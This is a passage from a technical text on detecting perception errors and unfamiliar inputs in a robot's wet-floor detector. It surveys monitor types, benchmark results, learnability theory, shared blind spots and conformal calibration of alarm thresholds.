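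Logical relations between propositions provide a third check. Since *dry* can only follow a spill, a report of *dry* in q0 means that either the report is false or the detector missed an earlier spill. Consistency checks like this one take only a table lookup, so they are always worth including, but they miss too many errors to rely on alone. For example, a robot that has missed a spill goes straight to the airlock and never visits the mat, so the contradiction that would reveal the error doesn't arise.

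More elaborate checks predict what should happen next. To detect changes in dynamics, Haider and colleagues train five neural networks on logged transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. Each network outputs a bell curve over possible next states. At each step, their monitor draws 200 guesses from each curve and compares all 1,000 with the actual next state. Mittag and colleagues' version uses the smallest of the 1,000 errors as the score, so the alarm sounds only if no guess is close. They call it PEDM, for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model.

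Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) add a guarantee to this idea in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. They want to catch changed dynamics and also states that the agent met too rarely in training. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train five autoencoders to reconstruct the next state when given the current one.
2. Run the agent in the training environment, collect the reconstruction errors and sort them. The threshold is the error at the fraction δ of the sorted list.
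3. In deployment, raise an alarm if all five errors reach the threshold.

The paper claims a detection rate of 1 − δ. With δ = 0.05, 95 per cent of the errors from the training environment lie above the threshold, so errors in a changed environment should exceed it at least as often. This assumes that the calibration errors are representative and that the change does not make errors smaller, but the procedure tests neither assumption in the new environment. The threshold also flags most familiar transitions, and the paper acknowledges that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate.

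Requiring all five errors to be large reduces false alarms but weakens the guarantee. If the five errors were independent and the change left them no larger than before, all five would exceed the threshold in only 0.95⁵, or 77 per cent, of transitions. The promised 95 per cent therefore holds only if the change clearly enlarges the errors. A missed spill does not enlarge them, because the robot still moves exactly as predicted.

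### Tests on a window of frames

A single frame of a stone corridor may look only slightly odd, but fifty such frames in a row are strong evidence that the robot is in a new building. Suppose a monitor's score has a standard deviation of 1, and stone floors raise its mean by 0.5. The AUROC on single frames is 0.64. Averaging the score over 25 independent frames reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 and raises the AUROC to 0.96. Successive video frames look alike, so the robot would need many more than 25 of them, or frames from different places, to reach the same AUROC.

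The cumulative sum test (CUSUM), which dates from 1954, does this without a fixed window. It keeps a running total

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − ν − k)

where e_t is the current score, ν its normal average and k some slack. With ν = 0.2 and k = 0.1, a stone floor that raises the score to 0.5 adds 0.2 per frame, and an alarm level of 2 is reached after ten frames. One stray frame at 0.9 adds 0.6, which drains away over the next six normal frames.

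A detector can also summarise the window with several statistics, such as its mean, variance, slope and range, and compare these with values from normal operation. Both methods add almost no computation to the score they build on, but they react slowly, so they suit lasting changes in conditions. A missed spill that lasts only three frames will usually be over before the total has grown enough to raise an alarm.

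### Results for wrong labels

For years, researchers studied how to detect novel inputs separately from how to detect misclassified ones. In 2023, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues argued in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection in Image Classification* that both aim to catch wrong outputs and that researchers should test all methods on that task. In their comparison, no newer method reliably beat plain softmax confidence.

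That finding has largely held. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) summarises later evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely detected failures better than simple ones, and a medical imaging benchmark in which no single score dominated. Shin and Kim followed the protocol from Jaeger's group to test 20 monitors on altered and naturally difficult ImageNet photographs. The table gives the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect outputs on three networks, averaged over 77 sets of images.

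| Monitor | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

The Mahalanobis distance performed worse than chance on the first network but respectably on the other two, so a published result for one network is weak evidence of how a detector will perform on another. CANARY matched or beat MSP on 379 of 385 combinations of network and image set, but its average gain in the table is below 0.01. A designer can therefore safely add features to MSP, but risks doing worse by replacing MSP with them.

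These networks sort inputs into 1,000 classes and a wetness detector uses only two, so the hospital would have to repeat the comparison on its own labelled floors before relying on the ranking.

### Results for unfamiliar images

OpenOOD, the standard benchmark for novel images, separates near shifts, in which the new images resemble the familiar ones, from far shifts, in which they don't. Far shifts are much easier to detect. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) compares nine monitors on a 200-class version of ImageNet. The best AUROC was 0.806 on a near collection of similar object classes and 0.953 on a far collection of textures.

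Part of that gap arises because the ImageNet version of the benchmark sorts collections into near and far by how hard they are to detect, as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains. But the gap persists when collections are sorted by content. With CIFAR-100's small photographs as the familiar data, the monitor in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) scored 0.842 on the similar photographs of CIFAR-10 and 0.9997 on handwritten digits.

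A stone corridor is much closer to a vinyl corridor than a handwritten digit is to a photograph, so the near figures are the relevant ones for the robot. Even these concern new kinds of object. The robot more often faces a covariate shift, in which the question stays the same and the images look different, and there the evidence is worse:

- *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) tested monitors that need no retraining on shifted versions of ImageNet. They performed poorly on small shifts and improved as the shifts grew.
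- In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), monitors had to pick out novel images under a covariate shift. Averaged over five collections, the AUROC was 0.63 for MSP, 0.68 for energy and 0.33 for a Mahalanobis monitor.
- *OpenEarthSensing* (2025), a benchmark of images taken from above the Earth, found that covariate shifts often made monitors reject classes they should have accepted.

Training a monitor on examples of what it should reject, such as photographs from one stone-floored hospital, can teach it mostly to recognise that particular collection. Lee and Kang fitted monitors on unfamiliar images and tested them first on other images from the same collection, then on a collection the monitors had never seen. With ImageNet as the familiar data, a linear score on the network's features had an AUROC of 0.989 in the first test and 0.917 in the second. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar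 data, its AUROC fell from 0.945 to 0.747, below the 0.808 reached by a formula with nothing to fit.

The exception was a monitor with a single adjustable constant. When the researchers chose the constant on a collection reserved for this purpose in the benchmark, almost none of the gain was spurious. This is a reason for the hospital to use simple monitors and to test them in a building that was not used to fit them.

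Results from photographs may not carry over to other sensors. *MOOD* (2026) applied the same kinds of monitor to networks that predict the properties of materials. The best unsupervised monitor averaged an AUROC of 0.531, barely above chance, whereas monitors commonly exceed 0.85 on image benchmarks.

### Results for sequences of decisions

A robot's actions affect what it sees next, which image benchmarks don't account for. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) was an early comparison of three ways to measure uncertainty in reinforcement learning, in which ensembles performed best. OOD-RL-Bench is a broader and more recent comparison of eight monitors.

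Mittag and colleagues tested the monitors in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that an agent lands by firing its engines. They fitted every monitor on 30 normal runs of up to 500 steps. They then did 20 runs for each of nine faults, introducing the fault at step 166. Some faults altered only the recorded observations, and others changed the simulation while the agent was flying.

Some scores rise during any landing, so the researchers compared each faulty step with the same step of a normal run. One monitor, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, had an AUROC of 0.901 when they compared late steps with early ones. Its AUROC was only 0.539 in the matched comparison, because it had mainly been detecting the passage of time.

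For seven of the faults, the table shows the monitor with the best AUROC. A "density" monitor estimates how common the current state was in normal runs. The delay is the average number of steps until the first alarm, and a delay of 334 means no alarm came before the run ended.

| Fault | Best monitor | AUROC | FPR95 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | Window statistics | 0.999 | 0% | 0.1 |
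| Abrupt shift in all readings | Density | 0.997 | 0.6% | 0 |
| Stuck engine control | Density | 0.919 | 51% | 45 |
| Every movement amplified | PEDM | 0.927 | 17% | 297 |
| Amplification that builds up slowly | PEDM | 0.869 | 49% | 326 |
| Delayed observations | PEDM | 0.697 | 85% | 323 |
| Amplification after one action only | PEDM | 0.636 | 88% | 334 |

It is easy to detect corrupted readings but hard to detect changes in how the world responds. Delayed observations are hard to detect because each reading is normal but arrives late. If the hospital robot's *wet* label arrived two steps late, the robot would already be in the airlock when the automaton received it.

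AUROC alone is not enough to choose a monitor, because it does not measure how quickly the monitor raises an alarm. PEDM had the best average AUROC, 0.874, but took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest error seen in normal validation data. Window statistics had an average AUROC of 0.839 and took 49 steps. For amplified movements, their AUROC was close to PEDM's (0.899 against 0.927), and they raised the alarm after 27 steps instead of 297. A lower threshold would make PEDM faster but cause more false alarms, a trade-off that is settled during calibration.

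CUSUM averaged 0.495, no better than chance, even though it should suit slow drifts. It works by adding up a score over time, so it can't detect drift if that score is uninformative.

Prashant and colleagues tested their monitor in four simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes in each. Its AUROC for changed environments ranged from 0.73 to 0.81, while PEDM's ranged from 0.65 to 0.80. In LunarLander, PEDM scored 0.648 in their tests and 0.874 in OOD-RL-Bench. The two papers used different faults and different ways of counting, and the choice of test affected the scores more than the choice between most of the monitors.

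OOD-RL-Bench has reported results only for LunarLander, with one trained agent that observes eight values. A camera produces far more values, and the density estimate in particular gets worse as the number of values grows.

### Labels from a vision-language model

A hospital could also do without a purpose-built detector and use a vision-language model, which relates images to text. *Interpretable Failure Detection with Human-Level Concepts* (2025) describes how CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, produces a confidence. CLIP turns the image and each candidate description into vectors and measures the cosine of the angle between them. A softmax then converts these similarities into probabilities. For a wet floor, with descriptions such as "a wet floor" and "a dry floor", this gives

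p(wet) = exp(c_wet / T) / (exp(c_wet / T) + exp(c_dry / T))

where c_wet and c_dry are the similarities and T is a scaling constant called the temperature.

The resulting number depends on T and on the wording, even though it looks like the probability of being right. If the similarities are 0.27 and 0.25, the confidence in *wet* is 0.88 at T = 0.01 and 0.73 at T = 0.02. Replacing "a wet floor" with "a shiny floor" would also change the confidence.

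A confidence is calibrated if labels with a confidence of 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Benchmarks of vision-language monitors mostly report AUROC, which measures only the ranking, and a monitor can rank well while being very poorly calibrated. For a yes/no label, changing T alters every confidence but leaves the MSP ranking unchanged. On ImageNet, the CLIP-based monitor in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reached an AUROC of 0.842 on a near collection and 0.967 on a far one. Ordinary classifiers also do worse on near collections. *OpenEarthSensing* found that vision-language monitors also got worse under covariate shift.

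Engineers can repair the calibration by choosing T on labelled photographs of their own floors. That value works for floors like those in the photographs, but a new building may need a different one. Until someone has measured the right value there, a shield should use the model's confidence only to rank its labels, not to estimate how often they are wrong.

Vision-language models are also harder to monitor. Nobody at the hospital knows which floors appeared among the 400 million training images, so there is no clear standard for calling a floor unfamiliar. The engineers would have to collect their own reference images and measure each new image's distance from them.

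### A choice for the hospital

MSP is the natural first choice for detecting isolated errors, and a feature distance can be added if it helps on the hospital's own images. To detect a change of building, the robot needs a window test, preferably on properties of the raw image, because Dario and colleagues found in runway tests that features can fail along with the network that computes them. The logical checks need so little computation that there is no reason to omit them. An ensemble or a transition model is worth the extra computation if tests on labelled floors, including floors from a building not used for fitting, show errors that the other monitors miss.

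| Monitor | Needs | Runtime cost | Hospital case it suits | Hospital case it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP or energy | The detector's logits | Almost none | Half-dried patch | Wet stone labelled "not wet" with high confidence |
| Mahalanobis or nearest neighbour | Stored training features or their statistics | Small, plus memory for neighbours | Polished stone | Film of clear water on vinyl |
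| Ensemble disagreement | Several trained detectors | One full pass per detector | Floor type on which the detectors differ | Error that all of them share |
| Autoencoder | Unlabelled home images | One extra network | Scratched lens, sensor noise | Film of clear water on vinyl |
| Checks across time, sensors and propositions | Known relations, perhaps a second sensor | Almost none | *Dry* reported in q0 | Missed spill followed by the airlock |
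| Transition model | Logged states and actions | Several small networks | Slippery floor, worn wheel | Missed spill that leaves the motion unchanged |
| Window test | A useful score for each frame | Almost none, but a delay | New building, evening lamps | Spill that fills only a few frames |
| Vision-language confidence | Text descriptions and labelled images to set T | One large network | Ambiguous floor in a building with no training data | Shiny dry stone reported as wet with high confidence |

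## Why confident errors can pass unnoticed

Silent mislabelling takes two failures at once: the detector gives a wrong label with high confidence, and the monitor raises no alarm. Its probability is

P(wrong label) × P(no alarm | wrong label)

Engineers can easily underestimate the second factor because they can measure it only on errors they have already collected. A monitor that catches four in five of those errors may still miss nearly all the errors in a new building if whatever misleads the detector there also keeps the monitor's score normal. This can happen in several ways.

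### Confidence that rises with distance

One would hope that a detector becomes less sure on floors unlike any in its training data. For a large family of networks, the opposite eventually happens. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved it for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn a number t into max(0, t). Take almost any input x and multiply it by a growing factor α. For one of the possible answers k,

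p_k(αx) → 1 as α → ∞

A ReLU consists of two straight pieces, so the whole network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The proof needs only the mild condition that no two logits have the same slopes within a region. The regions are convex, so a straight line can't leave one and come back to it. A ray from the origin therefore eventually enters a region and stays there. In that region each logit changes at a constant rate along the ray, and one of them has the highest rate, so its lead over the others grows in proportion to α. Softmax depends only on these leads, so the confidence tends to 1.

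A made-up detector with a single input shows the effect. Let x measure the fine texture in an image. Water smooths the look of matt vinyl, so wet vinyl scores about 0 and dry vinyl about 2. A small network separates them with the logits

z_wet = 4 max(0, 1 − x) and z_not = 4 max(0, x − 1)

On dry vinyl the logits are 0 and 4, and the detector outputs "not wet" with confidence 0.982. A flecked stone floor scores 5 even under water, which gives logits of 0 and 16. The detector then wrongly outputs "not wet" with confidence 0.9999999, higher than for any correct label it gave at home. The energy score also fails, because low energy is supposed to indicate a familiar input, and the energy is −16 on the wet stone but −4.02 on dry vinyl. Raising the softmax temperature lowers both confidences, but the confidence on the wet stone remains higher.

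Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can't be scaled up forever. They scaled up random noise until four trained networks reached 99.9 per cent confidence. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 to 28.1. After they forced the pixels back into the valid range, at least 98.7 per cent of the images still got a confidence above 95 per cent. Results were milder for real photographs. A network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test images and 0.800 on pictures of house numbers.

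They also tried training the network to be unsure on noise images and on the worst variations near them. Average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest possible with ten classes, but it stayed at 0.764 on the photographs of CIFAR-100, which resemble the training data. A new hospital floor also resembles the training data, so the hospital could not count on this remedy.

In the texture example, a monitor that measures distance in feature space would raise an alarm, because the second unit's output is four times its usual value. Such a monitor can detect an unfamiliar input only if that input's features differ from the usual ones.

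### Shortcuts and features that coincide

A shortcut is a property that predicts the label in the training data without being what the label means. Suppose almost every wet floor in the home photographs shows glare from the windows. The detector can do well by reporting *wet* whenever there is glare, and training doesn't require it to learn more about water. In a new building with diffuse lighting, a wet floor shows no glare. Its feature vector φ(x) is nearly the same as that of dry vinyl, so every score computed from φ(x) is too, including MSP, energy, the Mahalanobis distance and the distance to the nearest neighbour. Averaging over fifty frames doesn't help, because the average is also normal.

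Li and colleagues deliberately produced such an overlap in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained a network to classify images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95 per cent accuracy, and then showed it images of dogs. The network had not needed to learn the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the features it computed for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance.

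Broad training reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. To measure how much is left, the researchers fitted a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. This gives it information that no real monitor has. Even with the features of a very large network trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 percentage points short of perfect on unfamiliar images that resembled ImageNet. The researchers treat this shortfall as an error that no feature-based monitor can avoid, which slightly overstates the result because a curved boundary might separate more images than a linear one. Still, the best of six standard scores that a real monitor could use was consistently worse than the oracle.

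Sometimes the features do differ for unfamiliar images, but only in a few directions that the monitor has no basis for selecting. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the directions that best separated them from familiar ones, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. The directions that worked best for one collection of images made detection worse on others. By the same logic, a monitor tuned to detect polished stone could become worse at detecting a scratched lens.

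### Foreign images with a high density

A density model is separate from the detector and doesn't need its features. It estimates how probable each image is under the home distribution, p(x), and the monitor raises an alarm when p(x) is low. Nalisnick and colleagues reported in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) that such models can assign high density to kinds of images they never learned. Hein and colleagues cite this as a reason for not relying on them, and Li and colleagues list several studies in which foreign images even scored higher than familiar ones.

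This can happen even with a perfectly accurate density model. Suppose brightness at home follows a bell curve, scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A new building has very even lighting, so brightness there has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 on the same scale. The home model gives a typical home image a density of about 0.32 and almost every image from the new building a density of about 0.40. Low density therefore has an AUROC of 0.06 as an alarm score, far worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

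The gap grows with the number of properties. If an image has 768 independent properties of this kind, the image that is exactly average in all of them has the highest density. Real home images are practically never like that; their squared distance from the average is around 768, and the logarithm of their density is about 384 below the maximum. A featureless image close to the average would therefore seem extremely probable. A monitor could instead check whether an image's density is typical of home images, neither too low nor too high, but Li and colleagues note that typicality can be defined in several ways, which lead to different alarms, and that choosing among them can be arbitrary.

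They also explain why a better density model does not necessarily make a better monitor. By Bayes' rule, the chance that x comes from somewhere else depends on the ratio p(x | elsewhere) / p(x), and familiar data can only be used to estimate the denominator. In their example, familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve around 2, both with standard deviation 1. The correct density model for the familiar values gives an AUROC of 0.86. A wrong model, centred far below 0, gives 0.92 because it assigns lower density to larger values, which are more likely to be unfamiliar. Similarly, when the researchers gradually degraded a density model of ImageNet features, it became steadily better at detecting unfamiliar images.

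### When a monitor can learn what is unfamiliar

Each of these failures affects particular scores, so a better score might avoid them. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any training procedure can be guaranteed to find a good monitor from familiar data alone. Their framework has four parts:

- A domain is a familiar distribution together with an unfamiliar one. At runtime an unknown share α of the inputs is unfamiliar.
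- The domain space is the set of all domains that the monitor might face.
- The hypothesis space is the set of monitors that the procedure can choose from.
- The risk of a monitor h is R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h). In the simplest case, R_in is its rate of false alarms on familiar inputs and R_out is the share of unfamiliar inputs that it accepts.

The procedure receives n examples from the familiar distribution and none from the unfamiliar one, then chooses a monitor. OOD detection is learnable, in the strong sense used here, if the monitor's average risk approaches the lowest risk in the hypothesis space as n grows. This convergence must hold at a single rate for every domain under consideration and every α.

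If the domain space contains every possible domain, no procedure succeeds, for any hypothesis space that offers a real choice. The obstacle is overlap, meaning images that could come from either distribution. Suppose half of the home images and half of the images from a new building are indistinguishable, and the others are easy to tell apart. A monitor that accepts the shared images misses half of the new building's images. A monitor that rejects them raises a false alarm on half of the home images. The lowest possible risk is therefore

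0.5 × min(α, 1 − α)

which is 0 when α is 0 or 1, and 0.25 when α is 0.5. The training data are the same whatever α turns out to be, so the average risk of the chosen monitor is a straight line in α. To be near the optimum at both ends, the line would have to be near 0 everywhere. But in the middle no monitor can do better than 0.25.

Fang and colleagues prove that even without overlap, learning can be impossible when the unfamiliar images may lie anywhere outside the familiar ones, because a finite set of photographs doesn't show where the familiar region ends. Their proof assumes a hypothesis space of limited complexity, which ordinary neural networks have. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) show that learning remains impossible without that assumption, even if the required number of examples can differ from domain to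 domain. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) extend the theory in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, with matching impossibility results for AUROC, which measures how well a monitor ranks images rather than how accurate its alarms are.

Learning becomes possible when the domain space is smaller.

| Restriction on the domains | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| No overlap | Not in general |
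| No overlap, and finitely many possible inputs | Yes, with a flexible enough hypothesis space |
| A gap wider than τ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes, and with one sample size for all domains if the familiar region has a bounded width |
| No overlap, and a density that changes smoothly | Yes, with the same proviso |
| Finitely many familiar distributions | Yes, if and only if for each of them a single monitor is nearly optimal against all its possible unfamiliar partners |

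Digital images meet the condition in the third row, since a camera can produce only finitely many of them. This helps little in practice, because a greyscale camera with a million pixels can produce 256 to the power of a million images, and the theorem guarantees only that the risk falls eventually.

The gap condition is more useful. Garov and Chaudhuri propose accepting an input only if it could not be unfamiliar in any domain consistent with the training data. With a gap of τ, this rule is a nearest-neighbour monitor that accepts every input within a distance τ of some training example and rejects the rest. To avoid false alarms, the examples must cover the whole familiar region. If the region is R wide and has d dimensions, that takes on the order of (R/τ)^d examples. With R/τ = 10, three properties such as brightness, glare and texture need about a thousand examples. With the 768 features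 of a large network, full coverage is infeasible unless the familiar images occupy only a small part of that space.

In the hospital example, whether the impossibility theorem for all domains applies depends on what the operator knows. Suppose the robot will only ever move to one of five listed buildings, and their floors never look the same to the camera as those at home. The theorem then doesn't apply, and a single monitor can accept the home building and reject all five others. But the designer must know what those five buildings look like, which in practice means photographing them first. Knowing only that the robot will stay in hospitals rules out very little. And if a wet floor in one of the five looks exactly like a dry floor at home, the domains overlap, and no monitor that uses the camera alone can tell the two floors apart, however short the list.

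The theorems also concern novel inputs, whereas the shield depends on correct labels. Fang and colleagues define an unfamiliar input as one whose true class is missing from the detector's list of answers, so accepting any such input counts as an error. A dry rubber floor that the detector labels correctly would not be unfamiliar by this definition. Their results therefore don't prove that a monitor for label errors must fail in a new building. The positive results don't ensure that it will work either, since labels can also be wrong on familiar images.

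### Whether the standard scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from failures like those of the glare detector. They argue that using a classifier trained only on familiar classes to detect novelty is misconceived, and that a better score cannot fix the problem. Such a classifier learns features that separate the familiar classes, and how confident to be about which of them applies. Both the features and the confidence can stay the same when an input belongs to none of those classes.

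They support this by testing the usual remedies:

- **Ensembles.** Disagreement between plausible models shrinks as the familiar data grow, and it shrinks on unfamiliar inputs too. In a test with three classes, adding training data made detection worse, until it was hardly better than with a single model.
- **Training on outliers.** Teaching a network to be unsure on a collection of unfamiliar images improved the detection of most new classes. It also cut the network's accuracy on altered images of familiar classes by more than 10 per cent.
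- **An extra answer for "anything else".** They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It recognised bottles and cans as other things but failed on hamsters and mice.

OOD detection does work reasonably well on benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest this may be because real data and the benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. The scores can therefore work without measuring the right thing, and their success carries over to a new building only if its images have the same properties.

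The criticism is also weaker when the target is wrong labels. Li and colleagues count it as a failure that classifiers are unsure about ImageNet photographs with several objects in them, because those photographs are familiar. Uncertainty-based scores barely separated them from unfamiliar ones (the AUROC was around 0.6). But when two labels are plausible, the one the classifier picked may well be wrong, so its uncertainty is useful for detecting label errors. MSP's solid results at separating right from wrong outputs in Shin and Kim's comparison fit this reading. Overlapping features remain a problem whether the monitor is meant to detect wrong labels or unfamiliar inputs, because a wet floor with the features of a dry one gets a wrong label and raises no alarm.

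Li and colleagues accept that training on many classes generally helps, and that an "anything else" answer can work if its examples represent what the detector will meet. They consider it unrealistic to expect such examples for self-driving cars, which keep meeting different things. A hospital that knows which building its robot will enter next can collect representative photographs there, but it could also use them to retrain the detector to label the new floors correctly.

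### Shared blind spots

A monitor that uses the detector's features or training data tends to miss the same cases as the detector. Suppose one wet floor in 100 shows no glare, and the detector misses 90 per cent of these and 0.1 per cent of the others. It then misses about 100 in every 10,000 wet floors, 90 of them without glare. The table compares a monitor that reads the detector's features with a separate water sensor. Both catch 80 per cent of the misses with glare.

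| Second signal | Misses without glare caught | Other misses caught | Silent misses per 10,000 wet floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100 |
| Monitor on the detector's features | 5% | 80% | 87 |
| Separate water sensor | 80% | 80% | 20 |

An engineer who tested both only on ordinary misses would expect 20 silent misses from each. Even 20 in 10,000, a rate of 0.002, reaches the hospital's combined error limits for *wet* and *dry*.

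Good training practice can make the blind spot larger. Engineers often train a detector on artificially brightened or shifted images so that its outputs don't depend on such changes. Li and colleagues observe that using those same outputs to signal such a change works against this aim. As the detector gets better at ignoring lighting, its features become less useful for recognizing that the lighting is new.

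Combining two scores from the same network only partly solves the problem. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis distance to MSP and found that the sum helped some networks on images of textures, but was not clearly better than the separate scores on two other image collections. The gain should have been more consistent if the two scores failed on different images.

In Dario and colleagues' runway tests, basing the monitor on something other than the detector's features helped against noise but not against one kind of blur. Li and colleagues' tests of a very large network suggest what a separately trained model could add. Its features overlapped much less than those of small networks, but the overlap fell only slowly with network size for unfamiliar images close to the familiar ones.

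A different sensor can supply information that the camera image lacks. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft whose network estimated its position on a runway from camera images. The network had been trained on images from clear mornings. When rain began 20 seconds into the run, its errors rose sharply and immediately, and the aircraft left the runway in all 20 runs. The paper's design keeps a second measurement for such cases, for example from an inertial sensor, which records the vehicle's motion. Sinha and colleagues assume that this measurement stays accurate when the camera network fails, which has to be checked on a real robot.

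The check has to cover each cause of failure separately. A backup camera helps if the first has a faulty chip, but it records the same floor in the same light, and a second detector trained on the same photographs would probably take the same shortcut. Sena Ferreira and colleagues state more generally that backup sensors can't handle semantic shift, because the object itself looks different. A near-infrared sensor responds to the way water absorbs light, so missing glare affects it much less. But a scratch can impair both it and the camera if they sit behind the same window.

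## Setting the alarm threshold

Engineers have to decide how high a monitor's score must be before the robot stops. Conformal prediction is a family of calibration methods that turn scores into alarms, or into sets of possible labels, with a stated error rate. It requires the recorded cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. Independent cases from one hospital meet this condition, but a mixture of cases from two hospitals generally doesn't.

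### From recorded faults to a threshold

Sinha and colleagues, whose simulated aircraft left the runway when it rained, calibrated their monitor with a method that Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, had used to warn drivers of danger. It has four steps:

1. Run the robot many times while recording the monitor's score and the truth at every step.
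2. In each run, find the first fault, which is the first step at which the detector's error exceeds what the controller can tolerate. For a yes/no label, this is the first wrong label. Keep the monitor's score at that step. Runs without a fault contribute no score.
3. Call the set of these scores A, and the number of them |A|. At each step of a new run, compare the current score a with them and compute q = (number of scores in A above a, plus 1) / (|A| + 1).
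4. Raise the alarm if q ≤ 1 − δ.

Here δ is a tolerated risk, not the automaton's transition table. The method breaks ties between a and the recorded scores at random.

Suppose the hospital has recorded 99 faults and wants to miss at most 5 per cent of future ones. It sets δ to 0.04, because 0.04 + 1/100 = 0.05. The alarm then sounds when a new score is at or above the fourth-lowest recorded fault score. If the four lowest are 0.31, 0.35, 0.38 and 0.42, a new score of 0.40 has 96 recorded scores above it, so q is 0.97 and the monitor stays silent. A score of 0.45 has at most 95 above it, so q is at most 0.96 and the alarm sounds.

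When a new fault comes from the same source as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The monitor misses it only in the lowest four places. In general, if a run contains a fault, the probability that the monitor raises no alarm up to and including the first one is at most

δ + 1/(|A| + 1) + TV

The middle term allows for rounding. The example needs no rounding, so the miss rate is 4 per cent rather than 5. TV is the total variation distance between the distribution of recorded faults and the distribution of faults the robot meets in operation. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under the two distributions, and it ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they do not overlap.

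Calibration bounds the rate of missed faults however poor the score is, but a poor score causes more false alarms. If the score were pure noise, the same threshold would still catch 96 per cent of faults, but it would also raise the alarm on about 96 per cent of correctly labelled frames.

### Why the first fault is enough

At 10 frames a second, the monitor decides whether to raise the alarm 6,000 times during a ten-minute delivery. Successive frames look alike, so these decisions are strongly correlated, and a guarantee for each frame would not directly limit the chance that the monitor fails at least once in a run.

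Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring only that the alarm sound no later than the first fault. A monitor misses the fault only if it is silent on every frame up to that point, including the last, so the probability of a miss is no higher than the probability of silence on that last frame. Each recorded run supplies one such frame, and separate runs are independent, so the ranking argument applies. Alarms on earlier frames can only reduce the number of misses.

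*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses the same argument with human judgements. A person watches a robot's runs and stops each one that becomes unsafe. The monitor later raises an alarm when the robot's state is close to one of the recorded stopping points. If a share β of runs becomes unsafe and the monitor misses at most a share ε of those, the probability of an unsafe run without a warning is at most εβ.

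The hospital robot doesn't always need an alarm at the first wrong label. A missed spill in the corridor does no harm until the robot enters the airlock, so the engineers could record one score per faulty run, the highest up to the junction. These higher scores would allow a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms. A false *dry* at the junction leaves no time to wait, because the robot's next move may take it into the airlock.

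### How many faults the hospital needs

For a 5 per cent target, δ equals 0.05 − 1/(|A| + 1). It must be above zero, so the engineers need more than 19 recorded faults. If they have only 19, δ is zero and the alarm sounds at every step. With 20, the monitor stays silent only when the new score is lower than the scores of all 20 faults.

Luo and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the ranking can do much better when few faults have been recorded. Any such rule has a false-alarm rate of at least 1 − (1 + |A|)ε, where |A| is the number of recorded faults and ε is the permitted miss rate. With nine recorded faults and a 5 per cent target, the alarm sounds in at least half of all safe cases, however good the score is. In their experience, about 30 faults were enough for good results at this target.

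The hospital needs a stricter target. On polished stone, its detector misses one spill in five, so with a spill on one delivery in 20, about one delivery in 100 contains a missed spill. Suppose the hospital allots half of its limit of one wet entry per 10,000 deliveries to missed spills. The monitor may then miss at most

0.00005 / 0.01 = 0.005

of them, which requires more than 199 recorded faults. Collecting 200 would take about 20,000 ordinary deliveries. A better detector would not shorten the exercise, because halving the fault rate halves the number of faults required but doubles the number of deliveries needed to find each one. Staff could wet the floor before every trial and collect 200 faults in about 1,000 crossings, provided that their puddles resemble real spills.

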